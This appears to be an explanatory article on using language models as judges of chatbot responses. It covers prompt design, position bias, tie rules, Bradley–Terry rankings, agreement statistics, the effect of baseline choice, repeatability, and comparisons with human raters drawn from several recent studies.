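# Language models as judges of chatbot responses: how the choice of judge changes rankings and where judges disagree with human raters

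## How a language model is set up to score chatbot responses

LLM-as-a-judge is an evaluation method in which one large language model (LLM), the judge, assesses text written by other language models, the candidates. Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer that a program could check, and human raters are slow and costly. LLM judges are fast and cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges of 2026, whose verdicts cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand and took about three to six seconds each.

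*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and made the first systematic comparison of such judges with human voters. Developers now use judges to rank chatbots. They also train new models on preference labels supplied by judges, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes. To test whether a judge's output can stand in for human opinion, researchers compare it with a human reference, meaning votes or ratings that people gave to the same responses.

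### One request, from the candidates to the verdict

Suppose a user asks whether it is legal for their landlord to keep the whole deposit because of one scuffed wall. An evaluator sends the request to two hypothetical chatbots, Alder and Birch. Alder says in four sentences that ordinary wear does not count as damage, that the user should ask for an itemised list of costs, and that the next step is small-claims court. Birch opens with sympathy, covers the same steps at twice the length and gets one deadline wrong.

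The evaluator replaces the models' names with "Response A" and "Response B", because a famous name could sway the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by crediting the worse response to a strong recent model and the better one to an old, weak one. The names affected none of the five 2026 LLM judges by more than the study's threshold of 5 verdicts in 100. They did exceed that threshold for three of eight "typed decision models", a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Removing the names does not hide a model's usual layout and phrasing from the judge.

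The judge then receives one prompt with instructions, the user's request and both responses. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a complete protocol of this kind. The judge must decide which response serves the request better, write at most three sentences of justification, and end with a fixed line that gives the verdict as A, B or tie. A short program, the parser, finds that line, stores the letter and translates it back into the candidate's name. The justification does not affect the count, though a person can read it when a verdict looks odd.

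Some outputs contain no verdict that the parser can find. The judge may refuse a sensitive request, reach its length limit or end with a remark that fits none of the allowed forms. Han and Kim ran five judges on 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The parser failed on at most four of each judge's 10,000 outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 times, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39 times, and the other three judges never refused. In an early trial, a limit of 300 tokens (word pieces) cut off some outputs, so Han and Kim raised the target to 1,024.

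They treat a pair without a readable verdict as missing for that judge. This is safer than counting a refusal as a tie or a loss, which would penalize the candidates for something the judge did. However, refusals are presumably more common on sensitive requests, so a judge that refuses often will rank the candidates on a milder set of requests than the users wrote. This hardly matters at refusal rates below 1%, but a test set full of medical or security questions could push the rate much higher. Unreadable outputs are easier to prevent. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the software forces the judge's output into a fixed structure.

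### Comparing two responses or scoring one

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two responses to one request and names the better one or a tie. A short prompt for the deposit question could run as follows:

> You will see a user's request and two responses, A and B. Decide which one would help this user more. Consider whether the advice is correct, covers the question and is easy to follow. Ignore length and order. Give your reasons in two sentences, then finish with one line: "Winner: A", "Winner: B" or "Winner: tie".

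In direct scoring the judge sees one response alone and gives it a number on a fixed scale. When the number concerns a single quality, such as accuracy or empathy, it is a criterion score:

> You will see a user's request and one response. Score the response from 1 to 5 for accuracy only. Give 1 if the main advice is wrong, 3 if the main advice is right but a detail is wrong, and 5 if a specialist would find no error. Ignore tone and length. Give your reason in one sentence, then write "Accuracy:" and the number on the last line.

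Birch might get a 3 with the second prompt because of its wrong deadline, and a 5 with a matching prompt for empathy. Alder might get a 5 and a 2, respectively. These separate scores show the evaluator what each chatbot does well. A pairwise verdict is a single letter that depends on how much weight the judge gives to a kind opening compared with a wrong date.

Pairwise comparison suits responses of similar quality because it shows differences too small to change a score on a five-point scale. The judge also does not have to keep a constant standard over thousands of separate calls. The pipeline in *From Weights to Words* (2026) offers both formats, and its developers deployed the pairwise one because they considered each comparison local and so less affected by drifting scores. Zheng and colleagues likewise expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise results when the judge model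 changes.

The drawback of comparing every pair of candidates is the number of calls to the judge. For each request, nine candidates form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Some benchmarks avoid this by comparing each candidate only with one fixed model, the baseline opponent. Direct scoring needs one call per response for each criterion, and evaluators can score a candidate added later without comparing it with the others. They can also convert the scores into pairwise results by counting the higher-scoring response as the winner, although a coarse scale then produces many ties.

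In an experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, direct scoring was less affected than pairwise comparison by distractor features, which are attributes that a judge favours although they don't improve a response. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Coarse scales may explain part of that gap, since a small bias can leave a response's score unchanged. Still, a chatbot that has learned to use surface features that a judge favours can gain more from pairwise comparison.

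Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the question has a correct answer. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect solution in 14 of 20 gradings of maths problems. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem by itself first and added its solution to the prompt, the errors fell to 3 of 20.

### Longer conversations

Han and Kim kept only single-turn material, with one request and one response. Conversations of several turns are harder to judge because the quality of a later response can depend on what came before. The questions in MT-Bench, the test set of Zheng and colleagues, have two turns each. When the team split the turns across two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier response that the second question referred to. They therefore put the complete conversations of both chatbots into one prompt and told the judge to focus on the second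 question.

MT-Bench fixes the second question in advance, so both candidates answer the same one. Real users write their next message in reaction to the response they got, so two conversations that began with the same request soon differ in content, and the judge has to compare whole conversations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), the judge either scored one conversation for success from 0 to 10 or chose the more successful of two. For audio recordings, the researchers cut the conversations into overlapping snippets, compared the snippets, and chose the conversation with more winning snippets.

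### Order and ties

A judge may pick a response partly because of its position in the prompt. The standard remedy for this position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses. Suppose Alder's response is A in the first call and B in the second. The table below lists the possible combinations of verdicts, and its last column gives the rule that Han and Kim apply.

| Alder shown as A | Alder shown as B | Meaning | Result |
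|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Alder both times | Alder wins |
| B | A | Birch both times | Birch wins |
| A | A | first place both times | tie |
| B | B | second place both times | tie |
| tie | A or B | a winner in one order only | tie |
| A or B | tie | a winner in one order only | tie |
| tie | tie | no winner in either order | tie |

How often swapping the order of two responses changes the verdict depends on the judge and on how close the responses are. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of nearly identical responses, and GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in only 65% of cases. Newer judges are much more consistent on pairs with a clearer winner. To correct for chance, Lukassen and colleagues sent some prompts twice without any change and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed anyway from the share that changed after a swap. For the five LLM judges from 2026, the swap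 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

Judges still have difficulty with close pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles at equal length and four judges choose between the summaries, with no ties allowed. When the order of the summaries was swapped, the judges picked the same position again, and therefore the other summary, on 24% to 53% of pairs. The position they favoured depended largely on the layout of the prompt and was usually the one next to the article. When Zarei and colleagues allowed "equal" as a verdict and had the judges reflect on each criterion before choosing, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. These judges were older or smaller than the 2026 judges Lukassen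 and colleagues used, so the closeness of the summaries may not fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. Han and Kim's results lie in between, with judges giving consistent verdicts in both orders on 79% to 89% of pairs, uncorrected for chance, on real user requests with ties allowed.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such instability does less harm than it seems to, because it often comes mostly from the comparisons that matter least for a ranking. If two summaries are equally good, it makes little difference which one wins.

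Studies also measure position bias in different ways, and their numbers can't be converted into one another. Some report only the net lean towards one position. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this ranged across 21 judges from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B), where 0 means that the first response wins exactly half the time. A judge can have a net lean of zero and still change its verdicts when the order changes. If it sees 100 pairs in both orders, and picks whichever response comes first on 15 pairs and whichever comes second on another 15, the two leans cancel out but 30 pairs have no stable winner. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes the net lean, which it calls position bias, from these changes in verdict, which it calls position sensitivity.

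Instead of calling every inconsistent pair a tie, evaluators can discard such pairs, as the pipeline in *From Weights to Words* does. With thousands of pairs, they can also show each pair once in a random order, which halves the number of judgments and means the judge's position bias affects all candidates equally. The tie rule is the cautious choice, but it loses correct verdicts when a judge picks the right response in only one of the two orders. In *Judging the Judges*, the rule lowered agreement with the correct verdict by 3 to 13 percentage points on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set in which one response follows the instruction and the other merely looks better.

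### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons, with a tie as half a win. It works well when every candidate meets every other equally often. Suppose the evaluator adds a third chatbot, Cedar, and ends up with an uneven set of comparisons:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | 50 | Alder 30, Birch 20 |
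| Birch and Cedar | 100 | Birch 80, Cedar 20 |
| Alder and Cedar | 7 | Alder 6, Cedar 1 |

Birch has won 100 of 150 comparisons (67%), Alder 36 of 57 (63%) and Cedar 21 of 107 (20%). Birch has the highest win rate, but Alder won most of the comparisons between the two and did better against Cedar. Birch leads because two thirds of its comparisons were against Cedar, the weakest of the three.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opponents. It gives each candidate i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

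P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A computer looks for the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. One procedure starts every candidate at a strength of 1 and updates all the strengths in rounds, using the values from the previous round. A candidate's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two candidates divided by the total of their current strengths. In the first round, Alder gets 36 / (50/2 + 7/2) = 1.26, Birch gets 100 / (50/2 + 100/2) = 1.33 and Cedar gets 21 / (100/2 + 7/2) = 0.39, which is the same order as their win rates. But Cedar's strength has dropped, so wins against Cedar now count for less, and the second round moves Alder ahead of Birch, with 1.53 for Alder, 1.30 for Birch and 0.34 for Cedar. After more rounds, the strengths settle at a ratio of 6 to 4 to 1.

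These strengths reproduce the table. Alder should beat Birch with probability 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60, or 30 of 50. Birch should beat Cedar with probability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, or 80 of 100, and Alder should beat Cedar with probability 6/7. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 60, 40 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each side and add half an invented win in each direction to every pair they observed, since otherwise a candidate that never lost would get an infinite strength. The evaluator also has to report uncertainty, because two equally good chatbots could easily split 50 comparisons 30 to 20 by luck. Alder's lead over Birch is therefore weak evidence that Alder is better. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, uses the same Bradley–Terry model to compute its leaderboards from human votes. It publishes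 a rank spread next to each rank, the range from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. The model can be fitted to wins from any source, so researchers can compare a ranking built from human votes with one built from a judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

The model scores all candidates on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which Alder beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar and Cedar beats Alder. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles among triples of summaries, and found them in at most 1.7% of the triples whose three verdicts all stayed the same when the summaries switched positions. But few triples passed that filter (fewer than 165 of 800 for some judges), so the test provides little evidence about close calls.

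### Measuring agreement

Verdict-level agreement is how often a judge and a human reach the same verdict on the same item. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support responses, compared two judges, gpt-4o-mini and deepseek-v4-flash, with each other. They gave the same label to 66% of comparisons when "tie" counted as a label, and to 82% when the study excluded every comparison that either judge called a tie. The agreement expected by chance also differs, since random picks match a third of the time with three equally frequent labels and half the time with two.

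Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a judge and a human agree on 65 of 100 comparisons, and each picks A half the time. They would both pick A by chance in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5) and both pick B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. If each had picked A 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the same 65 matches would give a kappa of 0.17.

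Han and Kim used only votes in which the human had chosen a side, but their judges ended with a tie on 12% to 22% of pairs. Each of these ties counts as a disagreement and lowers kappa. When there are more than two raters or some ratings are missing, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which also sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and works for both categories and numbers.

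Ranking-level agreement is how closely a judge's ranking of the chatbots matches the ranking from human ratings. It is usually measured with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, so tau is (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89 if two pairs are reversed and 0.67 if six are. The measure is coarse with so few chatbots, because each reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.06.

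A judge that often disagrees with human voters on individual comparisons can still rank chatbots in the same order as they do, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose voters prefer the chatbot Alder in 60 of 100 comparisons and Birch in 40, and a judge disagrees with them on 35. If it reverses 18 of Alder's wins and 17 of Birch's, Alder still wins 59 to 41. If it reverses 30 of Alder's wins and only 5 of Birch's, Birch wins 65 to 35. The judge agrees with the voters on 65% of comparisons in both cases, but the ranking changes in the second because most of the errors favor Birch. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would even out random errors but would not correct a consistent bias toward one chatbot.

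Direct scores are numbers, and a difference between 4 and 5 should count for less than one between 1 and 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) handles this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the real variation among the rated items. In its basic form it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from disagreement).

Here two raters score two invented sets of ten responses:

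| Set and rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set, rater X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Narrow set, rater Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wide set, rater X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wide set, rater Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In both sets, the raters give identical scores to six responses and differ by one point on the other four, so the average gap is 0.4 points, which is small on a five-point scale. But the ICC is about 0.2 for the narrow set and about 0.9 for the wide one. In the narrow set, every response gets a 4 or a 5, so a one-point difference between raters is as large as any difference between responses, and one rater's scores are a poor guide to which responses the other rater found better. A low ICC can therefore come from careless raters or from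 responses that barely differ, and the spread of the scores helps to tell which.

The ICC has several versions, and the choice between them matters when one rater is stricter than the other. If a judge gives every response exactly one point more than a human does, the "consistency" ICC is still perfect, while the "absolute agreement" ICC is lower. The shift doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which chatbot is better, but it does matter to one who has set a minimum score of 4 for release.

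## Prompt, scale and baseline choices that move scores under one judge

If two evaluators use different judges to compare the same chatbots and get different rankings, they can attribute the difference to the judges only if they used the same responses, prompt, scale, baseline opponent, response order and sampling settings. Changing any of these can change a single judge's results, and so can running the judge again.

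### Prompt, scale and reasoning effort

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied these choices with ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the first task, the judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each sentence in the toxicity set. The researchers used the average human ratings as the reference. They tested each judge with three prompts (a bare instruction, a short guide with three examples, and a long guide that explained the points of the scale) and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), which gave 120 combinations each for sentiment and toxicity. They then converted all scores to the 1–7 scale.

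On average, a combination's mean score differed by 0.11 points from the human mean. The gap is small, but averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. On individual sentences, the judges were off by 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

The −3 to 3 scale caused the largest errors. Judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral". Since 0 is the middle of the scale, a harmless sentence scored 0 converts to a 4 out of 7. Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity error by up to 0.93 points. Longer prompts reduced the problem because they explained what the numbers meant.

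Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of judge model is the largest source of variance, but their rating results only partly support this. Changing the scale moved the average error by 0.13 points, changing the judge by 0.11 and changing the prompt by 0.10. The scale had the largest effect only because of the −3 to 3 version. The judge did determine the direction of the error, since each one tended to rate either too high or too low, and its tendency was the same for sentiment and toxicity.

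The second task supports the conclusion better. The judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The 60 combinations of judge, prompt and reasoning effort were correct on 96.5% of items on average, and the worst was correct on 92.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, so a mistake that nearly all judges shared would count as correct. They settled only the remaining 47 items by hand. On those 47, changing the judge changed 36.5% of verdicts, while changing the prompt changed 17.5%.

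Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of errors with the shortest prompt but 52% with the longest. Changing the judge shifted this share by 23 percentage points on average and by as much as 56. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which determines whether weak candidates get more credit than they deserve.

Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low changed their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and had no clear effect on the kinds of mistakes they made. But the judges were given the correct answer, so the task probably needed little reasoning. The result may not apply to choosing between two long responses.

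No judge matched the human toxicity ratings most closely under all twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first under four of them and ninth out of ten under two others. Comparing judges under the same prompt and scale is fair, but a different judge might come first under another prompt.

Pairwise verdicts on open-ended responses can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good responses to each of ten questions, using two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. After 20 runs with each prompt, the majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the majority on a near-tie can change from one set of 20 runs to the next.

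### How the baseline opponent changes a ranking

Benchmarks that compare every candidate with one baseline opponent rely on verdicts being transitive, meaning that if Alder beats the baseline and the baseline beats Birch, Alder should also beat Birch. Judges' verdicts aren't always transitive. Suppose a judge has no fixed weights for accuracy, completeness and tone, and goes by whichever difference stands out. Its three verdicts on the deposit question are each reasonable but form a cycle. It prefers Alder to Birch because Birch gets a deadline wrong, Birch to Cedar because Cedar leaves out the small-claims court, and Cedar to Alder because Alder sounds cold.

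Now suppose this happens often enough that, over 100 requests, the judge prefers Alder to Birch 60 times, Birch to Cedar 60 times and Cedar to Alder 60 times. The table shows each chatbot's win rate against the baseline, with 50% for the baseline itself:

| Baseline opponent | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 40% | 60% | Cedar, Alder, Birch |
| Birch | 60% | 50% | 40% | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
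| Cedar | 40% | 60% | 50% | Birch, Cedar, Alder |

Each chatbot comes first once and last once, even though the judge and the responses stay the same. In a round-robin tournament, where every chatbot meets every other, each wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three tie.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 model as the baseline. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three models of similar strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, reached about 21% in both cases. Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced non-transitive verdicts on instructions where swapping the responses changed none of its preferences. Allowing ties made non-transitive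 verdicts more common, and so did asking the judge to reason step by step, even though the reasoning reduced position bias.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders, no three of their 20 models formed a cycle. The ranking still depended on the baseline, because win rates can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half the time against each other, which suggests they are equally strong. But GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%, so a benchmark with Claude 3 Opus as its baseline would rank GPT-4 Turbo higher. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

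A round-robin tournament, with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the results, raised the Kendall correlation (tau) with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863. Among the 190 pairs formed by 20 models, this reduced the number ordered differently from the human ranking from 17 to 13. Both correlations include a correction for response length, which made a larger difference than the tournament. Without it, they were 0.632 and 0.684.

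The tournament also requires more comparisons, since adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 means comparing it with 19 others instead of one. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a smaller version that picks each opponent to be close to the new model's estimated strength. It needs about five opponents in this case, and its rankings matched Chatbot Arena almost as well as those of the full tournament.

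### Why the best and worst models make poor baselines

Many evaluators will keep using a single baseline because it requires fewer comparisons than judging every pair of models, so the choice of baseline matters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 difficult or creative requests. Five judges with open weights compared every pair of models on every request. The paper then compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Mid-ranked models generally made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set.

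A baseline separates two candidates on a request only if they get different verdicts against it. The strong baseline o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests are little help in ranking the others. A very weak baseline has the same problem because nearly every model beats it. With o3 as the baseline, two candidates got different verdicts in 45% of cases, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the most informative baseline.

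The choice of baseline affects how many requests a benchmark needs. Suppose one candidate does better than another in 55% of the cases where their verdicts differ. To detect this at the usual statistical thresholds, an evaluator needs 617 cases where the verdicts differ, which takes about 1,012 requests with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has too few requests for either baseline.

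The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. For each of the five judges, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. When the judges compared all pairs without a baseline, the best judge reached a tau of 0.51 and the worst 0.33, a difference of 0.18. This comparison is rough, since a set of 22 baselines is more likely to contain an extreme case than a set of five judges. The gap between judges also depends heavily on Qwen3 8B, a small model, and the other four judges are within 0.10 of one another.

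Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend testing a baseline on a small sample first. Ten requests were enough to identify the least informative models. With three candidates or fewer, evaluators don't need an outside baseline, because comparing every pair takes no more calls than comparing each one with a baseline. Evaluators also have to replace a good baseline over time, because stronger candidates push a mid-ranked model towards the bottom.

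### Position bias

Judges differ in the direction of their position bias as well as its size. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries in both orders. The table counts the pairs on which a judge chose the same position in both orders:

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |

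GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the second position here. In Yagubyan's main experiment it seemed to favour the first, since Response A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. The experiments used different prompts and kinds of text, which could explain the difference. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every Response A in Yagubyan's experiment, so it may have favoured its own text.

Evaluators can't infer a judge's position bias from a related model's. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no net position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a net bias of 0.125, so one position won about 62% of the time.

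When a judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order of the responses, a single call in random order is equally likely to favor either one. Finding these pairs normally takes a second call for every comparison, with the order swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a way to predict them from the first call alone, using a simple classifier trained on the judge's internal activations just before its verdict. The method requires access to those activations, so it can't be used with most commercial judges.

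### Repeating the same judgment

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. A few questions caused most of this, and the median was 4% to 6%. The figure also includes some position bias, because the order of the responses varied between runs. At a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so ordinary test sets should give more stable verdicts.

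A single direct score on Yagubyan's 10-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average gap between the two responses' scores was less than 0.4 points.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a larger test in which four judges on Google's cloud platform repeated the same comparisons ten times at a temperature of 0, with model versions, responses and response order fixed. On Arena-Hard, an older version of the benchmark above, any two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. All ten runs gave the same verdict on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For the other judges, the average disagreement between two runs ranged from 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. A likely cause is that cloud servers process many users' requests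 together, which slightly changes the arithmetic from run to run, though Ayyagari did not test this.

A judge can be repeatable and still be biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most stable of the four judges, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second summary almost every time the order affected its choice.

The lowest figure for repeatability comes from *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). The judge read all or part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked four solutions to each problem by these estimates, then repeated the calls. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 means an identical order. The median change in the estimates was only 0.007, but the smallest gap between solutions was typically less than a billionth, so even a tiny change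 could reverse their order. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence about how repeatable rankings are for chatbots that differ noticeably in quality.

In a second test, Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then sent the same requests again the next day. Only 78 of the rankings were identical, although 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. Rankings repeated on the same day were no more stable, so the overnight wait did not cause the changes.

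Most of this noise averages out over a large benchmark. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top three and the top five in all ten runs, though two Llama models with nearly equal win rates swapped places in four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Repeating judge calls does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a limited set of requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the Arena-Hard ranking, and a perfectly repeatable judge would also have left six unresolved. For a more precise overall ranking, an evaluator should add requests before repeats. Repeats are more useful for close individual comparisons, where Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority to match the result of 50 runs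 with 95% probability.

A few repeat runs are also necessary before comparing two judges, to measure how much a judge's rankings vary between runs. Two runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on Arena-Hard gave rankings with an average Kendall's tau of 0.90. If its ranking and another judge's also had a tau of 0.90, the difference could be only run-to-run noise.

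## Where judges and human raters disagree, and where raters disagree with each other

How often a judge agrees with human raters depends on who the raters are. The user who asked about the deposit, a group of a hundred strangers and a housing lawyer could each prefer a different response, in which case no judge could agree with all of them.

### What a human reference measures

Each vote on Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) comes from a single user, who can also press "tie" or "both are bad" and sees the models' names only after voting. The voter is the person who wanted the answer, so the vote is good evidence that a response suited its reader, but weaker evidence that it was correct, since people often ask about things they don't know. Users also write their own requests, so usually nobody else votes on the same pair, and we can't tell from the votes how many other users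 would have agreed.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of many lay people, which estimates what a typical member of the group thinks. Averaging cancels out individual errors, but it can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a blunt response a 2 and half give it a 6, the average is 4, a score that no rater gave.

Experts can check things that lay people can't, such as whether Birch's deadline is wrong. But they are expensive and may care about details that don't matter to users.

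The choice of raters can matter more than their number. Joty (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had raters from the United States and from mainland China assess 626 pairs of images and prompts about food, fashion and architecture. Raters within each group agreed well (alpha of 0.86 and 0.74), but the two groups' evaluations were weakly negatively correlated (−0.12). Joty chose images likely to divide the groups, so this correlation doesn't describe ordinary material, and chatbot responses may divide people less. But a judge that closely matched one group on these images would have disagreed with the other. Joty therefore recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

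### The MT-Bench agreement study

The best-known evidence in favour of judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They collected responses from six models to the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, which cover eight areas, including writing, maths and coding. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues counted the 58 human raters as experts, although most were graduate students. Each rater compared responses to at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged all the pairs.

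The researchers then calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater gave the same verdict, and how often two raters did:

| Verdicts compared | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with the user on 87% of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Zheng and colleagues concluded that language-model judges could become a new standard for benchmarks. Later benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, rank models on judges' verdicts alone.

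### Why equal agreement is not enough

In these results, judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. Concluding from this that judges can replace human raters requires several assumptions, some of which do not hold.

The two agreement rates are only comparable if they cover equally difficult comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. The 85% excludes ties, so it leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order, which were probably the hard ones. The human votes were not filtered this way. With ties included, GPT-4's lead is 3 percentage points on the first turn and disappears on the second. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but not that it agrees more often.

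The test pairs also have to resemble the ones an evaluator cares about. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models of very different strength. A test set that includes both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 has many pairs that are easy to judge, while a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot has mostly hard ones.

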